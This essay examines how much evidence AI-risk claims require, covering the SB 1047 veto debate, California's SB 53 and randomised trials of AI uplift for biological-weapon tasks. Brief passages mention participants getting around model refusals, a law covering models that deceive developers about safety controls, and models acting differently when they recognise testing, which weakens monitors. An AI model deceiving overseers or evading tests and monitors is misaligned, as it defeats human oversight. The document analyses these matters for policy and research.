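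Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's post. One possibility was that inventions rarely kill everyone, so AI probably won't. Alexander replied that one can choose the comparison to suit the conclusion. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions, but about a dozen times a more intelligent species has grown out of an earlier one, and each time the earlier one disappeared. Another possibility was that extinction is only one of very many possible outcomes. Alexander replied that if a hundred-mile alien starship approached Earth, thinking up more things the aliens might want wouldn't make it safer. The last possibility was that people must treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it, and here Alexander referred to his essay on the phrase "no evidence". As he tells it, doctors said early in the pandemic that there was no evidence of the coronavirus spreading between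 people, when nobody had studied it, and treated this as a reason not to take precautions.

Alexander is right that uncertainty gives no reason for calm. But his rule that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50% offers little guidance. It gives 50% to both "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will kill everyone with a virus", although the first must be more likely. His own estimate of the risk was 33%, which he presented as a judgment reached by thinking about the question.

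Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy, because they say that nobody knows the risk and then argue about what a state may do. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could know that if forecasts in this area are worthless. The same reader suggested that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

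### What Mowshowitz said about the veto

Mowshowitz does not mention the Law of No Evidence in his post on the veto, though he does call one of Newsom's stated reasons, that the bill left out small models, "bullshit", the word he used in the law. Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect", and Mowshowitz didn't believe that he would have signed a bill that covered more companies. Mowshowitz argued that powerful people make up a new reason when the real one would sound bad. As in the law, he treats what a speaker chose to say as a clue to the speaker's motives, but he was responding to the complaint about small models, not to Newsom's demand for evidence.

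In his blog post *Sad times for AI safety*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended Mowshowitz's coverage, saying that Mowshowitz had answered "every conceivable counterargument". A commenter called Malcolm disagreed. He thought Mowshowitz had ignored perhaps Newsom's best reason, the demand for "empirical evidence and science".

Malcolm was largely right. Below the paragraph with those words, Mowshowitz wrote only that Newsom was clearly going to sign some AI bills and that people should be careful what they wished for. Later he said that some opponents of the bill liked the idea of focusing on "scientifically proven" harms because it would let them avoid dealing with existential risk. He didn't say what evidence there was for the dangers the bill addressed, or how much evidence a legislature should need. He did argue at length that rules about how people use AI come too late,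 because nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release or undo the damage. That is a reason to act before the harm occurs if the harm is likely enough, but it doesn't show that the harm is that likely.

Aaronson answered more directly in the comments. If people in 1939 had considered only the "proven, established" harms of nuclear energy, he wrote, they would have found a few cases of radiation poisoning and dismissed any controls on uranium as hysterical. Several readers objected that physicists already had a theory of how a bomb would work. Aaronson replied that good estimates of its power came only around 1943, and that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt wrongly said a bomb would be too heavy for a plane. The example answers people who insist on observed harm, but not those who ask for evidence of any kind, because the physicists of 1939 had laboratory results. As an equivalent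 for AI, one of the sceptical readers suggested testing whether models can help terrorists make viruses, and agreeing in advance on severe restrictions if they can.

In his reference post on the law, Mowshowitz accepts courtroom standards of proof for imprisonment, which is consistent with part of Newsom's demand. Narayanan and Kapoor share Mowshowitz's worry about the abuse of state power and extend it to regulation. On that reasoning, the standard of proof should rise with the severity of the rule, so requiring a company to publish its safety plan should take much less proof than forbidding it to build a model.

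### Whether the demand cuts both ways

Those who ask for evidence usually treat inaction as the default. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the International AI Safety Report for saying that policymakers face a dilemma between acting on limited evidence and waiting until it is too late. The post supports general preparedness for emergencies but calls for much stronger evidence before anyone takes drastic action on AI. A commenter replied that keeping things as they are is also a decision that needs justifying. The writer answered that money not spent on AI could go to causes with proven benefits. That is a good point about charity, but a legislature that rejects a safety bill doesn't free up much money for those causes.

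A similar dispute arose over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put the risk at 2.6% and criticised the book for not justifying its extreme pessimism. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that it is "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive.

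A reader asked how that could be anything but a problem with the idea. Harms answered with an example. Suppose you give some wild theory a 1% chance, and somebody offers a bad argument for it. You still give it about 1%. If asked why you don't believe it, you should say "my prior is low", since the bad argument hasn't made the theory any less likely. The reader replied that if a leading expert writes a whole book with nothing convincing in it, that does count against the theory.

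Both of them have a point. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a weak book counts against its thesis to the extent that a true thesis would have produced a better book. Harms accepted this for theories that predict plentiful evidence, but he said the theory that AI is dangerous isn't one of them, and that the authors had kept the book short and simple for the general public. If so, its weakness should lower a reader's estimate that the thesis is true only a little. It is still a good reason not to share the authors' near-certainty, and Harms himself thought a lay reader who came away as pessimistic as they are would be making a mistake. His answer also means that a sceptic who says "my prior is low" has to explain why on grounds other than the book's faults.

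In the second exchange, under the LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a user called 1a3orn argued that people who are more than 99% sure of doom because they understand how intelligence works should be able to predict other surprising things first. An astronomer who warns of an asteroid can tell you where to look in the sky. If MIRI's theory supports such confidence, 1a3orn wrote, its lack of distinctive predictions is "an absolutely immense red flag".

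Another user replied that people worried about AI had made good predictions. About a decade earlier, they had said that AI as capable as people might be only ten or twenty years away, that it would be one general system able to act on its own, and that companies would race to build it and neglect safety. 1a3orn answered that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had predicted much of this without expecting doom, and that MIRI had been wrong to expect clever algorithms to matter more than computing power. The other user then pointed out that the demand for predictions applies equally to optimists, because if both sides expect the same things until the very end, neither has made a prediction that could prove it wrong.

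Rapid progress in AI is evidence against those who expected none, but it doesn't help decide between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. The demand for predictions applies most strongly to whoever is most confident. Going from a 10% chance of doom to 99% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 900, while going from 10% to 20% takes a ratio of only 2.25. The same arithmetic applies to optimists, who would need evidence about 110 times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't to go from 10% down to 0.1%. Another participant in the thread noted that most people who want to slow AI down claim only that the risk is at least 5%, or that nobody knows what it is.

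### What California did next

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for the kind of analysis he had said was missing. Its leaders were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach but endorsed no particular bill.

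The group counted jumps in AI capabilities as evidence of risk, even though no disaster had occurred. Wiener's office quotes the experts in *What They Are Saying*, a press release from September 2025. They wrote that in the three months since their draft, evidence had grown that AI models add to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and so had evidence for concerns about losing control of AI. They pointed to "concerning capability jumps" in the companies' own reports.

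Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer about how well its safety controls work, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who reveal serious dangers. The state can fine companies that break these rules, but unlike SB 1047, the law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes. It consists mostly of what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, and it includes the two kinds of provision that Lofgren and Eshoo were willing to support in 2024.

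## What studies of AI and biological weapons found, 2024 to 2026

California's SB 1047 was meant to cover several dangers, including AI help with making biological weapons. Researchers can study this danger without waiting for an attack by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as web search. Usually, they run a randomised trial in which one group gets the internet and the other gets the internet plus AI. OpenAI and the research institute RAND had both published such studies by the time legislators debated the bill in the summer of 2024, and neither had found statistically significant uplift.

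### The null results of 2024

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. Participants spent about three hours answering questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. On a 10-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not statistically significant.

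That last statement depended on a statistical correction. Someone who makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the AI has no effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten would have to meet a threshold of 0.5%. OpenAI applied the correction because it had compared several measures on several tasks. In a footnote, it conceded that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so had not corrected. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the footnote "extremely dubious" and pointed out that people with AI had done better in virtually every condition.

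Marcus had a point, because the Bonferroni correction is poorly suited to a safety test. It reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" that would warn of a dangerous model, and said that in such a test missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. In OpenAI's defence, the critics singled out total accuracy after seeing the results, which the correction is meant to discourage.

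Even without the correction, the study could detect only what OpenAI called "very large effect sizes". With about 25 people in each arm, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of around 0.7 standard deviations, which would lift an average participant above three-quarters of the comparison group. Correcting for ten comparisons would raise that threshold to about one standard deviation.

The gap between experts and students is also hard to interpret. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

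Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe a longer RAND exercise in which twelve teams of three people each planned an attack in one of four invented scenarios. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours each. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the teams without it 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

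With so few teams, RAND would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI had raised the plans' scores by about 1.4 points. The results are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. This is decent evidence that those two models did not help planners much, but it does not rule out a small benefit.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. RAND added a team skilled at getting around the models' refusals, and that team got the highest score, 5.24. But fewer experts graded its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND credited the team's biological score mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers.

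Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. They also said they had not measured how far beyond, so their study could not show how long this would remain true. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their results. RAND had tested the ability to write a plan and OpenAI the ability to find information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon.

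### What the sceptics asked for

Sceptics could also point to the earlier evidence for the danger, much of which was weaker than these two studies. Late in 2023 a critic on LessWrong checked the citations about biological risk in a policy paper, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify. Many led back to one experiment by Soice and colleagues. Three small groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic and received alarming answers, but no group tried to find the same information with a search engine.

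The critic observed that this kind of research could never have shown that AI is harmless. The chatbots would have given the same answers whether or not a search engine could also supply them, so the answers are almost no evidence for or against the claim that AI adds anything beyond what a search engine provides.

The critic wanted restrictions on open models to be supported by evidence that AI provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information stops them from making weapons. If nearly all the difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in obtaining materials or growing them in quantity, a perfect source of information would barely change the risk.

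A co-author of a follow-up experiment, which also lacked a search-engine group, conceded that including one would have made the work substantially more rigorous and that the results did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk. But the researcher stood by the claim about future models, arguing that even if everything is already in textbooks and journals, a capable model is a cheap tutor that can answer the questions a newcomer to a laboratory would otherwise take to a senior student. The researcher also asked whether people who were confident that AI would not help with biological weapons would bet on it having almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

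The bet is a fair challenge, since drug research and biological weapons development draw on much of the same knowledge. But it is relevant only to the demand to show that AI adds something. AI could speed up drug research by trained laboratory staff without getting an untrained person past the practical obstacles to making a weapon.

Defenders of the policy paper also objected that it did not claim existing models were too dangerous. The critic replied that the paper kept changing its time frame, describing the danger of models indefinitely far in the future but recommending action for the present.

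In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made the sceptical case more formally in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Their co-authors included Sayash Kapoor, who had argued against basing policy on extinction estimates, and Stephen Casper, who would soon warn that demanding too much evidence can stop governments from getting it. The team found that the research was young and often speculative or unclear about its methods, and concluded that current models did not pose an immediate risk. They noted that nobody had studied how better access to information affects later steps, such as laboratory production.

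They were right about that gap, but their conclusion about information was too strong. They wrote that the available evidence suggested AI did not meaningfully increase the risk that somebody could plan and carry out an attack. That conclusion relied heavily on the RAND and OpenAI studies, which were too small to detect a moderate effect.

### Safeguards before proof

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used before, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the company's own trials with novices showed "notable uplift" on the acquisition of biological weapons, and that this contributed to the decision. Some uplift studies of the period had as few as eight to ten participants. A sceptic could have raised most of Walsh's objections to the 2024 work, but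 Anthropic acted without waiting for a study that answered them.

In December 2025, OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, again with Level 3 protections, it said it was "not sure" how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

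By early 2026 the burden of proof had largely reversed. In 2024 an inconclusive result had served as reassurance, but now the companies were adding safeguards while admitting that they did not know how large the danger was. Adding safeguards under that uncertainty is easier to justify for a company restricting its own product than for a state restricting everyone's, and it does not show that the danger is large.

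### The trials of 2026

A mid-2026 literature search found 20 relevant papers, including 11 trials comparing people with and without AI. The clearest positive result comes from Zhang and colleagues. They gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult computer-based problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Because the whole interval is far above 1, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

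On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them. A person could therefore have improved their score on many of these tasks by copying the model's answer, which takes no skill useful in a laboratory.

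AI also improved experts' written plans in a 2026 trial by Anthropic with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI earned 0.64 of the available marks on average, against 0.37 for those with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

The best evidence on practical work, which is far less dramatic, comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, compared with only ten in an earlier laboratory trial. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the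 safety classifiers off. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

The trial's main outcome was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

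Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the formula for null results, the finding is about two-thirds as likely if AI doubled the odds as if it had no effect, and about 0.28 times as likely if AI tripled them. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against a tripling than against a doubling.

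The partial results favour AI. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

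After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. A newspaper could fairly report this trial as "no significant difference", but by the model's estimate, a reader who took that to mean "AI does not help" would probably be wrong.

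Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident in it, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

### Why the novices failed

Some people took the laboratory trial as proof that tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice, protects the world from amateurs. Others thought the mid-2025 models were not yet good enough. Which explanation is right affects how much better models should be expected to help amateurs, since they can correct bad advice but cannot replace years of practice.

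In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness. It focused on a choice of materials that participants could make entirely at the computer, where AI should have been most useful. The original trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones and then used those.

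By the new count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, so the practical part of the task looks much less difficult than before. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to mistakes by the models and report that 2026 models no longer make several of them. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

This is a good reason not to apply the null result of 2025 to the models of late 2026, but it doesn't measure how much those models would help a novice. Some of the people who chose the wrong materials would presumably have failed later anyway, and the 29 who chose well may have been more careful than the rest. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined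 laboratory experience, which deserves some weight, but they report no trial.

### Which claims have support

The sceptics' claim that AI offers no more than a search engine was defensible in 2023, but it has now been proved wrong for work done on a computer. Sceptics also asked for proof that information is the main obstacle, and no study has provided it. If information had been nearly the whole problem, the AI group in the laboratory should have done much better than the internet group, but any advantage it had was modest.

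Researchers have also tested the stronger claims without finding support for them. RAND did not find that 2023 models made attack plans more workable, and Hong and colleagues did not find that mid-2025 models helped more novices complete the central tasks. Neither result rules out a smaller effect.

The studies' largest gap is the lack of evidence on people who already have some training. The search in mid-2026 found no trial of experienced biologists using AI in a laboratory, although most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. The trials also leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and their participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

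Records of real attacks cannot yet show whether AI has made biological attacks more common. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, out of 209,706 attacks of all kinds, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody. At fewer than one attack a year, even a doubling of the rate would take a long time to detect. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases the company found in which scientists had used Claude for risky biology research. These cases show that people ask for such help, but there is no comparison to show how much difference the help made.

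Tests can also miss evidence of risk if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Transformer notes that models seem increasingly aware of being tested, which makes a reassuring score harder to trust. A clean record from monitoring a model at work can be weak evidence too. If a monitor caught only one in five episodes of misbehaviour and never raised a false alarm, no alarm would still be 80% as likely when the model was misbehaving as when it was not.
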